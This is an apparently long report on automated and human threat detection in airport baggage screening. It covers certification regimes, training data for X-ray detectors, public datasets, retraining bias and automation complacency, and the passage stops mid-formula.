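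Those experiments did not show whether professional training protects against the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested new US screeners and found that, despite their training, they too missed more threats when threats were rare. Because the screeners were new to the job, the study cannot show how years of experience change the effect.

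*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, found that when threats are rare, screeners' criterion shows a large and reliable shift towards "no threat", with no consistent change in sensitivity. Donnelly and colleagues also explain that hits and false alarms both fall, and that people clear images faster.

Donnelly and colleagues review eye-tracking studies showing that when targets are rare, people look directly at fewer objects in each image, so they miss some targets because they stop searching too soon. Asking them to flag suspicious objects more readily would not help them find an object they never looked at.

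Another possibility is that many of the misses are slips. Someone who has pressed the "clear" key a hundred times in a row may press it again before noticing the target. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* describes an experiment in which the effect disappeared once participants could correct their last answer. In later experiments, this option made only a marginal difference when the search was difficult. Searching a full cabin bag is difficult, so slips probably explain few of the misses at checkpoints.

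The size of the effect at a real checkpoint is uncertain. Threats there are far rarer than in any of these experiments, which would make it larger, but threat image projection adds fictional threats to the images of a few per cent of bags, which may offset this. Feedback also matters, as the meta-analysis found larger shifts in experiments that told participants after every image whether they had been right. At a checkpoint, a screener may learn from the manual search that a rejected bag was harmless, but usually doesn't find out about a threat that got through.

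A screener's hit rate from a laboratory test with many threats probably overstates how many they would catch at a checkpoint, where threats are rare. But if the hit rate is lower at the checkpoint mainly because screeners apply a stricter criterion for calling something a threat, they also raise fewer false alarms, and comparing hit rates alone makes them look worse than they are. The software has an advantage here because its threshold stays where the airport sets it.

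### The US covert tests

The most quoted figures on human screeners come from the United States, and they are the least suitable for this comparison. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes covert tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general in April and May 2015 that raised questions about parts of TSA's passenger screening. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got prohibited items through in 67 of 70 attempts, the source of the often-quoted 95 per cent failure rate. In November 2017, ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80 per cent for a later round. The inspector general kept the detailed results classified.

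Covert tests measure the whole checkpoint, though research papers sometimes treat their failure rates as a measure of visual search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, for example, gives miss rates of up to 95 per cent for baggage screeners and up to 30 per cent for radiologists. A checkpoint can fail a covert test because the equipment raises no alarm, a screener clears the image, or the officer who opens the bag does not find the item. The item may not even be in a bag, since testers also carry items on their bodies. The inspector general's public summary in 2017 listed weaknesses in equipment and procedures as well as in screeners' performance.

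This is one reason the US figures differ so much from the 79 per cent reported by Buser and colleagues, who left out all tests with items on the body. The difficulty of the tests may explain much of the remaining difference, but it is impossible to say how much without the classified results. Replacing the person who reads the images with software would fix only the failures in reading the image.

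### Published figures for machines

Research papers have cited hit rates of 75 to 90 per cent and false alarm rates of 6 to 20 per cent for explosives detection in cabin bags. These figures are for EDS of the European Standard C2, which lets passengers leave laptops in their bags. Nobody outside the testing system can check the figures against the standard, because its requirements are confidential.

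If the lower hit rate goes with the lower false alarm rate, as it would along a single ROC curve, the machines' d′ is about 2.2 at the low end of both ranges and 2.1 at the high end. The screeners tested by Sterchi and colleagues averaged 2.25 for familiar items. These similar values do not show that machines and screeners perform equally well, because the machines were looking for explosives and the screeners for prohibited items, in different images. The ranges also allow a d′ as low as 1.5, for a machine with 75 per cent hits and 20 per cent false alarms, or as high as 2.8, for one with 90 per cent hits and 6 per cent false alarms.

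These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Manufacturers have since released equipment that meets the newer Standard C3, which allows liquids to stay in the bag too, and have replaced the detection algorithms several times. The newer products are probably better, but the public announcements of 2026 do not include the figures needed to confirm this. SeeTrue (2026), a developer of detection software, reported successful laboratory evaluations and a demonstration of alarm-only viewing at Nashville International Airport, but gave no hit rate or false alarm rate. Smiths Detection (2026) also omitted both rates when it announced its European test result.

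### What a certificate shows

Without published rates, buyers rely on official tests. In Europe, laboratories in several countries test equipment under ECAC's Common Evaluation Process. According to ECAC (2025), a full test generally starts with a smaller trial run, which shows whether the system is good enough to justify the cost of the rest. The main test then establishes whether the system meets the standard, and further exploratory tests cover matters outside it. The manufacturer trains the laboratory's staff to use the equipment but may not be present during the test.

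The performance requirements are classified as "ECAC/EU Confidential". Even the manufacturer gets its detailed results only orally, with code names for the threats. For a cabin baggage explosive detection system, these results include detection rates and the false alarm rate on the laboratory's harmless bags. The figures needed to compare machines with screeners therefore exist, at least for explosives.

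A 2023 European Commission regulation provides for three standards for automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS), but leaves their content to a separate decision whose details are restricted. By July 2026, ECAC listed systems from two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, as meeting Standard 1. Each works with particular CT scanners.

A pass shows that one configuration met a minimum level in a laboratory. The configuration includes the scanner, the version of the algorithm, the trays and the way staff use the equipment. ECAC told Smiths Detection in a letter that a scanner's pass under Standard C3 was valid only for the listed configurations, with liquid containers of no more than two litres.

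Two products on the same list may differ widely, because a pass shows only that a system met the minimum. The test compares systems with a secret threshold, not with people, so a pass does not show that a system is better than a screener. The test also takes place in a laboratory, so it cannot establish how often a system will flag ordinary passengers' bags at a given airport.

The public list also does not show how many times a system failed before it passed. ECAC circulates successful results to its member states but reports failures only to the manufacturer. If a system slightly below the standard had a 20 per cent chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would have a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one of three.

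National authorities do not always wait for the common test. Smiths Detection (2024) announced in October that the Dutch national coordinator for security and counterterrorism had approved its APIDS. In Germany, the interior ministry worked out certification requirements with the federal police. On that basis, Frankfurt Airport was using the software with more than 50 CT scanners by January 2026, as Passenger Terminal Today's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* reported, although the system did not join ECAC's list until April.

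The United States has its own levels. In August 2026, Smiths Detection (2026) announced that its software for CT scanners had achieved TSA's "Level 2AB" certification. The announcement is unclear about what this certifies. The company first describes it as a certification for prohibited item detection software, then as confirmation that the software meets TSA's most rigorous standard for detecting explosives. It does not explain what "2AB" means or which items the test included. It says the software identifies the images that need an operator's attention, as it would in alarm-only viewing, but does not report that TSA has allowed screeners to stop viewing the others.

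GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes the general form of the US requirements. Each detection standard lists the items that equipment must detect, a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate. A government laboratory tests the equipment under controlled conditions, and TSA may then try it out at selected airports. For the standards that GAO reviewed, equipment reached airports two to seven years after the standard was approved. The US and European systems moved closer together in June 2025, when TSA joined ECAC's programme as an associated authority.

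### Checks after installation

A scanner that passed its test when new may not perform as well years later. GAO found in 2019 that TSA had no process for ensuring that its equipment still met detection requirements after installation. TSA relied on certification before the equipment reached an airport and on regular calibration afterward. To calibrate an EDS, a screener runs a kit with objects of various densities through the machine and checks that they appear correctly on the monitor. This shows that the machine is working, but a machine could pass the check even after its ability to detect explosives had declined.

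GAO had evidence that the performance of screening equipment can decline in use. In 2015 and 2016, the Department of Homeland Security removed a sample of explosives trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners from airports and tested them in the laboratory. Some no longer met the required detection rate, the required false alarm rate or both. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance. The result is a reason to check baggage X-ray machines too, but it does not show that they had deteriorated, because the sample did not include any.

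Checking installed scanners is difficult because TSA cannot bring live explosives into an airport, and a large scanner is hard to move to a laboratory. TSA has therefore chosen to measure parts of the detection process separately, such as image quality. This is a sensible substitute because, if the software has not changed and the images are as good as they were in the laboratory, the software should still detect what it detected there. But an image quality test cannot show whether passengers now pack different things or new kinds of threat have appeared.

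TSA adopted a review policy in 2020 and revised it in 2023 to call for reviews every two to three years. On its web page about the report, GAO counts its recommendation for a policy as implemented but rates the reviews themselves as only "partially addressed". It credits TSA with notable progress on hold baggage systems but remains concerned about whether the reviews collect enough data. In February 2026, TSA told GAO that it had carried out a plan to test CT scanners for deterioration and would provide the results, which GAO still had to assess. By July 2026, TSA had installed 1,162 CT scanners at 296 airports, according to AFAR's *TSA's New Security Scanners Could Mean Stricter Carry-On Size Limits*.

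In Europe, test results have no expiry date, and equipment stays on ECAC's list until the standard it met becomes obsolete. ECAC notes that EU member states may then no longer use equipment that meets only that standard. This removes outdated models but does not detect changes in an individual machine's performance.

### Who approves a retrained algorithm

Retraining a neural network changes the numbers that determine its output, so the new version may detect some items better and others worse. Under the European process, the type of change determines the type of test:

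| Change | Procedure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware not tested before | Full test | New scans made in the laboratory |
| Detection software only | Simulator re-test | Raw data stored from an earlier full test of identical hardware |
| Change that should not affect detection | Configuration change | Evidence from the manufacturer, reviewed by a test centre |

A retrained detection network belongs in the second row. The laboratory does not need to rescan any bags, because it can run the new software on the stored data. Representatives of the participating states must then endorse the report, with at least six votes in favour. A successful result makes the product eligible for the EU's approval mark, but each national authority still decides whether to approve it for use.

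The third row depends partly on the manufacturer's judgement. ECAC's request form (2023) describes it as the route for changes that the manufacturer believes do not affect detection. A test centre checks the claim. In 2022, for example, a German centre reviewed evidence from Smiths Detection about changes to a scanner, according to ECAC's *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)*. ECAC's list of APIDS also marks a change to the Smiths Detection system in May 2026 as not affecting detection.

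Some detection software, such as SeeTrue's, runs on scanners made by another company. ECAC counts the software that reconstructs the image as part of the configuration. If the scanner's manufacturer changes that software, the detection algorithm may receive slightly different images from those it was tested on, even though its developer has changed nothing.

In the United States, too, new detection software has to pass certification before TSA installs it, so airports can have different versions. In June 2019, TSA was updating 62 per cent of its checkpoint X-ray machines of one type, because only one of the two manufacturers had completed certification.

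A developer might retrain a network in days and then wait months for approval before any airport may use it. The group that allocates European tests normally meets about three times a year, although it can deal with urgent requests sooner.

Testing on stored data makes approval faster. But if a developer submits many versions and learns roughly where each one did badly, the software may gradually improve on the test without improving as much on real bags. Giving results only orally and under code names limits this risk. Stored data also cannot include items that nobody had scanned when it was collected, so software that learns to detect a new kind of weapon needs new scans for testing as well as training.

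## What training data the algorithms need

A developer who wants software to recognise a new kind of weapon needs scans of that weapon, usually a great many, and a person has to mark the weapon on each one. Scans of harmless bags are easy to collect because every open lane produces them, but scans of bags with weapons or bombs are scarce. Many of those that exist show staged bags or come from a different type of scanner.

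### How a detector learns

A detector is a neural network, a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. One version of the detector YOLOv8 in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* has 43.6 million of them. Each training image comes with a label, a record of what the image shows and usually where. Training repeats four steps:

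1. The network takes in an image and puts out boxes, with a score for each category of item.
2. A formula called the loss turns the difference between this output and the label into a single number, $L$.
3. The training program calculates how $L$ would change if each weight $w$ rose slightly.
4. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest form, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where the step size $\eta$ is a small number such as 0.01.

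A common loss for the category is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the labelled category. If the label is "knife" and the network assigns "knife" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. A second part of the loss grows with the gap between the network's box and the labelled one.

Developers usually start with a pretrained network rather than random weights. In the comparison, every network had first trained on everyday photographs, which taught it to detect edges and simple shapes, and then went through the X-ray images up to 100 times. Training for too long can make a network memorise its training images, so developers stop early and keep other images back for testing.

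Training treats any area without a label as harmless background, so forgetting a label does more harm than leaving the image out. Suppose nobody labelled a knife, and the network correctly gives a 0.9 probability that it is a knife and 0.1 that it is background. Training treats "background" as the correct answer, so the loss is 2.30 (−ln 0.1), and the program adjusts the weights to make that detection less likely.

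Researchers who made a corrected version of SIXray, the subway collection with over a million images, used a new detection method to search its supposedly harmless images and checked the candidates by eye. They found 2,578 images with prohibited items, more than a fifth of all the positive images then known. They may have missed others, because they only checked what their method flagged.

### Class, box, outline or volume

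The simplest label is a class, such as "contains a knife", for the whole image. It is quick to add but doesn't show where the knife is, so the network has to learn that from the images and may instead learn some other feature they share. Most detectors train on boxes, which mark the object's location, although a box around a diagonal knife also includes much of what surrounds it.

An outline marks exactly which pixels belong to the object. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *XSeg* that their team of security and imaging experts spent a year outlining the prohibited items in 98,644 images, using a general-purpose outlining network to produce first drafts. The experts corrected 10,000 drafts, retrained the network on them and repeated the cycle five times.

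Outlines probably help somewhat. Michael, Alansari and colleagues (2026), in *DERA*, trained a detector with outlines as well as boxes and gained 3.1, 1.6 and 2.4 points of average precision on three public collections. Their detector also had an extra branch for picking out edges, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the outlines. The finished detector needs no outlines at the checkpoint.

Labels can also be finer than a checkpoint needs. Gao and colleagues separate scissors with metal handles from scissors with plastic handles, which makes no difference to whether a bag should be stopped. CASRA notes that the more detailed the categories on display, the more often software will name the wrong one.

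A label in a CT image has to cover a volume, so an annotator can draw a three-dimensional box or mark the small cells of the image that make up the object, slice by slice. Labels for explosives describe the material more than the shape. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Automated Threat Recognition For Aviation Security Applications* describes software that assesses each cell together with its neighbours and ignores the shape of the threat, because US guidelines prohibit using shape as a criterion for this kind of detection. A collection of images labelled with the outlines of guns is therefore of little use for training such software.

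### Why checkpoints supply so few threats

CASRA asked makers how many images they need to add a new item. One said a few hundred, another about 2,000, and a third, Neural Guard, tens of thousands. The number depends on how varied the item is and how closely it resembles harmless objects. In 2020 a manager at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also said some models need tens of thousands of labelled images per class, according to HSToday's *DHS S&T Awards $142K to Cignal for Artificial Intelligence Model Training*.

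Ordinary traffic cannot supply that many threat images. At ten threats per million bags, the rate in the earlier example, collecting 10,000 would take a billion bags, even if screeners found every threat. Those images would be spread over every kind of threat, with hardly any examples of the rarest. They would also be a biased sample, because the airport can label only the threats somebody noticed.

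Developers therefore create threat images by obtaining weapons, packing them into bags and scanning them in many positions, which CASRA describes as slow and consequently expensive. Scanning the same few weapons repeatedly is cheaper, but it increases the number of images faster than their variety.

Harmless examples can dominate training even when there are plenty of threat examples. SIXray has about 118 supposedly harmless images for every labelled threat image, and every image also contains many harmless areas. One remedy is a "focal" loss, which Michael and colleagues use. It multiplies the ordinary loss for each area by a factor such as $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. An area with $p = 0.95$ then counts for 0.0025 of its ordinary loss, so difficult areas have more influence on the weights. This helps the network make better use of rare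 examples but doesn't supply more of them.

*From Data to Detection*, an EU-funded study published in February 2026, identifies this shortage as the main obstacle to automated weapons detection. According to the EU Global Threats programme, the study found that current systems remain "data constrained", particularly for objects rarely found in baggage, such as firearm parts. Because the items that traffickers move are changing, the study recommends that certification tests include regular advice from firearms experts. Its main proposal is a European reference library of X-ray and other sensor data for training and testing, in place of separately funded projects. The programme's summary gives no figures for how much accuracy would improve with more data.

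### What the public collections contain

Academic researchers mostly use a handful of public collections. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* (Takele, Velayudhan and colleagues, 2026) added IEDXray, a collection for explosives. All the collections in this table consist of flat, colour-coded images, and none contains CT volumes.

| Collection | Images | Share with a listed item | Items | Scanner and site | Bags |
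|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIXray (2019) | 1,059,231 | 0.84% as first labelled | Guns, knives, scissors, hand tools | Dual-energy; several subway stations | Real |
| OPIXray (2020) | 8,885 | 100% | Four kinds of knife, scissors | Dual-energy; international airport | Staged by security inspectors |
| HiXray (2021) | 45,364 | 100% | Chargers, laptops, tablets, phones, water, cosmetics, lighters | Dual-energy; international airport | Real |
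| PIDray (2021) | 47,677 | 100% | Twelve kinds, including guns, knives, tools and sprays | Dual-energy; airport, subway and railway checkpoints | Collected at working checkpoints, some items deliberately hidden |
| XSeg (2026) | 98,644 | 100% | Thirty kinds | Many scanners; airports, subways, parcels | Mostly reused collections, with additional operational and synthetic images |
| IEDXray (2026) | 17,360 | Mixed threat and harmless images | Inert explosive devices and their parts, ordinary electronics | One dual-energy model | Staged |

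Takele and colleagues list SIXray with 1,050,302 images in their own comparison, which is the number without a labelled threat.

SIXray's share of threat images comes closest to that of real traffic, but it is still more than 800 times the share in the million-bag example. Its images also show the bags of subway passengers. Commuters carry different things from holidaymakers, and they haven't been told to take out their liquids.

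HiXray contains X-ray images of real airport bags, which airport security staff labelled. Its "prohibited" items are mostly things that many passengers carry and that some airports want scanned separately, and there are no guns or knives. A detector that does well on HiXray could help staff check whether passengers have left a laptop in the bag, but that result is little evidence that it can find weapons.

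The OPIXray dataset contains X-ray images of real kinds of weapon in bags that inspectors arranged at an airport. Gao and colleagues classify it as synthetic, but other researchers use that word only for computer-made or merged images. PIDray is more varied and includes guns, but every image contains at least one prohibited item. Testing a detector only on such images therefore can't show how often it raises false alarms on harmless bags, although it can show when the detector draws a wrong box beside a right one.

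XSeg has the most threat images of these collections, but not all of them are new, because it includes PIDray and two other public collections. Good results on both XSeg and PIDray are therefore not independent. Gao and colleagues started with about 150,000 images and removed many that were small, oddly shaped or noisy. This cleaning makes training more stable, but a checkpoint still has to screen bags whose images come out badly.

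IEDXray is furthest from ordinary traffic, since researchers built the devices and packed the bags themselves. But they separated the training and test images unusually carefully. All images of one assembled device in one arrangement go into the same set, so a network cannot score well merely by remembering a device it has already seen. This avoids the problem with the earlier TSA-funded project's 3,366 images of ten blunt weapons.

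The public image collections differ most from what a modern airport produces in the type of scanner used. They contain only flat images, while the detection software on Europe's official list works with CT scanners, and the United States has installed more than a thousand of them. Public research can show which methods are promising, but a product for a CT lane needs data that hardly anyone outside the industry can get.

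### Ten detectors on six collections

Papers on baggage detectors often differ in which images they use, how they divide them and how they calculate scores, so their results are hard to compare. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* addresses this by training and testing ten detectors under the same conditions on six image collections: the corrected version of SIXray, OPIXray, HiXray, PIDray, CLCXray (which covers blades and liquid containers), and a collection made with three different scanners.

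The ten detectors covered the main families of network. Some were convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns. Others were transformers, which relate distant parts of the image to each other, and others were hybrids of the two. Three had extra modules designed for X-ray images.

Averaged over the six collections, the detectors' mean average precision (mAP) ranged from 0.734 to 0.826. The transformer Co-DETR had the highest average, but no detector was best on every collection. Adding any one of the three X-ray modules to YOLOv8 lowered its average from 0.799 to about 0.73. The researchers suspect that the modules, which other teams had designed around older detectors, fit badly into a newer one.

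The detectors' average scores differ by about 0.09, but the scores of a single detector, Co-DETR, differ by three times as much between collections, from 0.653 on the three-scanner collection to 0.928 on OPIXray. Some of that difference is due to harder test images. Still, knowing only which network a product uses gives an airport very little idea of how well it will work.

The comparison also showed no clear link between the size of a collection and the scores on it. Co-DETR scored higher on OPIXray, with 8,885 images, than on HiXray, with 45,364. This does not refute the EU-funded study's conclusion that a lack of data is the problem, because the six collections contain different items in different bags, and comparing them cannot show how adding images to one of them would affect the scores. A researcher could test that by training the same detector on growing portions of one collection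 and keeping the test images fixed.

The two findings are also compatible if variety matters more than volume. Ten new pistols scanned in ordinary passengers' bags could add much more than another thousand scans of a pistol already in the collection. The EU-funded study describes a need for "a significant diversity of quality data", and providing that diversity is expensive.

### From one scanner to another

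Two scanners can produce quite different images of the same bag. The scanners may differ in X-ray energies, detectors, wear and how they turn measurements into colours. Gao and colleagues show that images in the PIDray and PIXray datasets have a greenish tint that those in HiXray lack.

Some detection software is particularly sensitive to these differences. Add-on products for 2D X-ray machines typically sit between the scanner and the monitor and analyse the same coloured picture that the screener sees. Because this software never receives the scanner's measurements, what it learns depends partly on the manufacturer's choice of colours.

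The three-scanner collection, called EDS (unrelated to explosives detection systems), was designed to test this. The researchers packed bags with ten kinds of everyday object, including knives, bottles and laptops, and produced 14,219 images. A detector is trained on images from one scanner and tested on images from another, which gives six pairings.

Across all ten detectors and six pairings, the mAP ranged from 0.342 to 0.702. These scores are low, but the comparison did not include training and testing on the same scanner, so it does not show how much of the difficulty comes from changing scanners. The choice of training images affected accuracy. On the same test images from the first scanner, YOLOv8 scored 0.587 after training on images from the third scanner but 0.454 after training on images from the second.

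Co-DETR performed best, with an average of 0.653 against 0.547 for YOLOv8. The researchers think this is because transformers learn more general features of an object. Co-DETR is also much larger and took 187 milliseconds per image, compared with under 8 for YOLOv8, though either would be fast enough for a baggage lane.

Hossain and colleagues trained a detector on SIXray and tested it on OPIXray and HiXray without adjusting it. They describe its performance on both as strong. The HiXray result is hard to interpret because SIXray and HiXray have no item types in common. The collections also differ in both bags and scanners, so either or both could explain a difference in scores.

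Training on more varied images can help a detector work on a different scanner. *On the impact of using X-ray energy response imagery for object detection* (2021) tested whether detectors trained on images from one scanner could find laptops in colour images from another. A detector trained only on colour images had an average precision of 0.763. Adding the high-energy, low-energy and effective atomic number images to the training set raised it to 0.835. The gain could be different for small weapons, because laptops are large and easy to see. *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) also tested firearm detectors across scanners, and added harmless objects shaped like firearms. A training set needs such objects too if the software is to tell them apart from firearms.

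Makers seem less worried about differences between two scanners of the same model. Most told CASRA that their software needs no calibration beyond the scanner's own, although one asks airports for sample images and adjusts its software if necessary. For a new scanner model, they may need to retrain the network and, under the European system, have the new combination of scanner and software tested.

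### Inserted threats and simulated scans

A developer with many harmless images and few threats can combine the two. Airports already do this to test screeners, through threat image projection. The physics is simple in principle. If a bag lets through a share $T_b$ of the X-rays at some point and a knife lets through $T_k$, both together let through

$$T = T_b \times T_k.$$

If the bag lets through 40 per cent of the X-rays and the knife 25 per cent, the merged image should show 10 per cent where they overlap. One scan of a knife can then be added to images of thousands of different bags, and nobody has to label them by hand because the software records where it put the knife.

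The calculation has to use the scanner's measurements at each energy, because multiplying the colours in the finished image has no physical meaning. The result is still approximate, because a real beam contains X-rays of many energies. The first object removes more of the low-energy ones, so the second object stops a smaller share of the X-rays that reach it than the formula predicts. In CT, a convincing insertion must also reproduce the noise and distortions that a dense object causes elsewhere in the image.

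Small errors of this kind matter because every inserted threat may share them. CASRA warns that a network could learn to recognise the traces of merging instead of the threat. It would then do very well on merged test images, which have the same traces, and badly on scans of real threats. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* cites a study in which training with inserted threats made detection worse on real examples. Developers should therefore test on real scans, whatever data they use for training.

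In 2023, manufacturers disagreed about whether to train on real recordings alone. Pangiam, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection had done so, while two smaller firms used both real and synthetic images. Rapiscan considered merged images helpful for flat X-ray but less so for CT. *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening* (Bahic) later reported that the Chinese manufacturer Nuctech was training on simulated CT data together with selected real scans. The article relays the company's own account and includes no test results showing what the simulated data contributes.

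A full simulation needs no real bags. A program fills a virtual suitcase with models of objects and calculates what a scanner would record. In July 2026, DHS announced a set of 250 simulated CT images, made by the company Cignal, that resemble scans from TSA's newest machines. FedScoop quotes a spokesperson who said that such methods can rapidly generate data "at scale". This first set is too small to train a detector if each class needs hundreds or thousands of examples, but developers can use it to get to know the data and try out software. Larger sets may follow, according to Passenger Terminal Today.

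Simulated images are only as varied as the models and packing rules behind them. Passengers pack wet towels, souvenirs and tangled cables, and a program that leaves these out will produce tidier bags than real ones. Harmless bags are easy to scan, so simulation is most useful for threats, where unrealistic images also do the most damage.

### Learning from few examples, or none

Few-shot learning is meant to reduce the number of examples a network needs. The network first trains on common items with many images, then adapts to a new item using only a handful. One public collection for this purpose has 15 kinds of item for the first stage and five for the second. The method works best when the new item resembles the old ones. A network trained on several kinds of knife adapts more easily to another knife than to an object with an unfamiliar shape.

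Anomaly detection learns only from harmless bags and flags whatever looks unusual, so in principle it could find a weapon that nobody has ever scanned. However, unusual things in passengers' bags are nearly always harmless, so an airport would have to deal with many false alarms. A few of the manufacturers in CASRA's survey already offered some form of anomaly detection in 2023.

For explosives, a developer can use a description of the material instead of example images. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built a CT detector that needs no training images. It compares each cell of the scan with a statistical description of how strongly the materials of interest weaken X-rays. The method for setting the detector's threshold automatically was unfinished, so the researchers chose a single threshold by hand and used it for every image and material, which they acknowledged was not ideal. The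 approach adapts quickly to a new material. The laboratory describes neural networks as more powerful but slower to adapt because they need so much data.

### Sharing data and opening up the scanner

Each maker and each government has its own images, and few share them. Neural Guard told CASRA that it had a database of over ten million images of prohibited items. A new competitor would have to build its own collection from scratch, however good its algorithm.

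The European library proposed in *From Data to Detection* would address this, and the United States is planning something similar. In a 2025 request for information, *Screening System Data Consortium Cooperative Research and Development Agreement*, DHS announced plans for a consortium of public and private bodies to collect, curate and distribute sensor data for detection software. A government shutdown delayed the first meeting with industry, and DHS was still asking for comments on a draft agreement in June 2026. With a shared library, developers would not each have to stage the same threats. The library would have to cover several types of scanner, or its users would have trouble moving from one machine to another.

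In an open architecture, scanners use common data formats and interfaces, so an airport can run one company's software on another company's machine. The main candidate for the common data format is DICOS, a format for security images based on the one hospitals use. In 2023 CASRA knew of no finished open standard that would let outside developers have their software certified on recorded images.

Takele and colleagues ran into this obstacle. Their scanner produced coloured pictures but gave them no access to the underlying dual-energy measurements, so IEDXray contains only the pictures and lacks the data most informative about the material. An open format would have solved that problem, but the researchers would still have had to build every device themselves.

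### Secrecy, privacy and outside tests

Governments have good reason not to publish everything, because a large public set of threat images, together with the software's answers, could help someone work out what the software misses. Privacy is also a concern, since an image of a passenger's bag can reveal medicines, sex toys or religious objects. The EU-funded study's library is therefore meant to be "legally compliant, and ethically managed".

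The restrictions also keep out people who could improve or check the software. John Fortune, who manages the DHS screening programme behind the simulated images, said in HSToday's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate Launches Synthetic Baggage Image Tool* that only a limited number of images of specially packed bags are available for training. To see them, developers must pass a vetting process that he called "prohibitive for some".

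Secrecy matters mainly for images of threats, and privacy for images of ordinary bags. Staged harmless bags raise neither concern, and HiXray shows that real airport images can become public too. Outside researchers could therefore measure false alarms without seeing secret images, if makers gave them access to the software.

Hit rates are harder to measure, but measuring them doesn't require anyone to hand over the threat images either. A laboratory can keep its images, run an outsider's software on them and release only the totals. European test centres already run new versions of software on stored scans, but the results stay confidential. Publishing an overall hit rate and false alarm rate for each product would let buyers compare products while telling an attacker little about any particular item. The case for keeping even those totals secret seems weak to a buyer, though a government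 might reasonably worry that a low hit rate would encourage attempts.

### The bags nobody labels

Airports that use detection software collect new images every day, and most makers told CASRA that they use such feedback from the field to train the next version. One retrains its software periodically and adjusts the thresholds. Neural Guard saves images and improves its software when a customer comments on something.

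Under alarm-only viewing, this feedback leaves out every threat the machine misses. Bags that trigger an alarm get a label because a screener looks at the image and may send the bag for a search, but nobody looks at the rest, so they stay unlabelled.

In the million-bag example, the screener sees 100,008 alarmed images. If the screener judges them all correctly, the developer gets nine new threat images and 99,999 examples of false alarms. Training on these images would mostly teach the software to raise fewer alarms. The airport would notice the drop in false alarms at once, but not a simultaneous fall in the hit rate.

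The records cannot show the hit rate. Nine true alarms could mean the machine found nine of ten threats, or nine of a hundred. The number of alarms and the screeners' decisions would be the same in both cases.

What happens next depends on how the developer treats the cleared bags. Suppose 100 knives and 100 tools of some prohibited kind pass through, and the software flags 90 of the knives but only 20 of the tools. If the developer assumes that every cleared bag was harmless, the new training data contain 20 tools labelled as threats and 80 unlabelled ones that count as background. With a loss of $-\ln p$, and if the flagged and missed tools look much alike, the network does best on average by giving such a tool a threat probability of

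$$\frac{20}{20+80} = 0.2.$$

For the knives, the figure is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the new version would flag the knives and clear nearly all the tools, so retraining would make an existing weakness systematic. The effect would be smaller at a real airport, where far fewer threats would be missed and the training set would also include staged threats with correct labels. But rare items have few correct labels to offset the wrong ones.

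If the developer leaves out all cleared bags, the wrong labels disappear. The software can then learn something from the 20 tools it found, but those are probably the ones it already recognised most easily. It learns nothing from the 80 it missed, so it may keep missing similar tools no matter how many updates it gets.

Screeners also introduce errors. When a screener dismisses a true alarm, the developer receives an image of a threat labelled "harmless". That label looks more trustworthy than the assumption that a cleared bag is harmless, because a trained person examined the image.

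These consequences are deduced from how the labels arise, not measured at an airport. CASRA's survey does not cover how makers treat cleared bags in retraining. The closest real example is the SIXray dataset, where a later search found 2,578 images with prohibited items among the supposedly harmless ones.

Assisted viewing leaves fewer threats unlabelled than alarm-only viewing, because the screener sees every image and can label a threat that the software missed. Threats that both miss still go unlabelled. An airport could collect data from assisted viewing for a while before it switches to alarm-only viewing, and human review of a sample of cleared bags could then supply some of the missing labels. But real threats are so rare that most of the threat examples have to be staged. The person who packs a test bag knows what is in it, so the label is correct whether or not the machine raises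 an alarm.

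## What automation complacency is and what it is not

Assisted viewing protects against the software's misses only if screeners keep searching the images that raise no alarm. The main worry is automation complacency, in which a person checks an automated system less than the task requires and so doesn't notice a failure.

The term comes from aviation, where early definitions described a state of mind. In 1976 the coding manual of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) quotes this definition but adds that researchers agree little on what complacency is or how to measure it. An investigator would struggle to establish after a crash whether the pilot had felt self-satisfied.

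Newer definitions describe what people do. According to Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, they generally share three conditions:

1. A person monitors an automated system.
2. The person monitors it less often than is optimal, or less often than some norm requires.
3. A failure follows from this, typically because the automation goes wrong and the person reacts too late or not at all.

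An accident at Detroit in August 1987 shows how the conditions work. An airliner took off without its flaps and slats extended and crashed, killing 154 people. The warning system was not working and failed to alert the crew. The crew had also skipped the taxi checklist, which would have led them to check the flaps. Prinzel treats this as complacent reliance on automation. The second condition is easy to establish because the norm was a written checklist. It is harder to know why the crew skipped it, since people also skip checklists when they are distracted.

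A screener has no such checklist for an X-ray image, so somebody has to decide what counts as enough checking.

### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised the main objection to the concept in 2000. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they wrote that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the fault may lie in poor system design. A missed failure also doesn't prove that the operator checked too little, because even someone who divides their attention between several displays in the best possible way will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when a failure occurs. Merritt and colleagues call it somewhat circular to infer complacency from an error, since the definition already assumes that complacency leads to errors.

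Checking a reliable machine less often can even be the right thing to do. A full search of an image without an alarm is worth the time only if

$$q \,\Delta h\, L > c,$$

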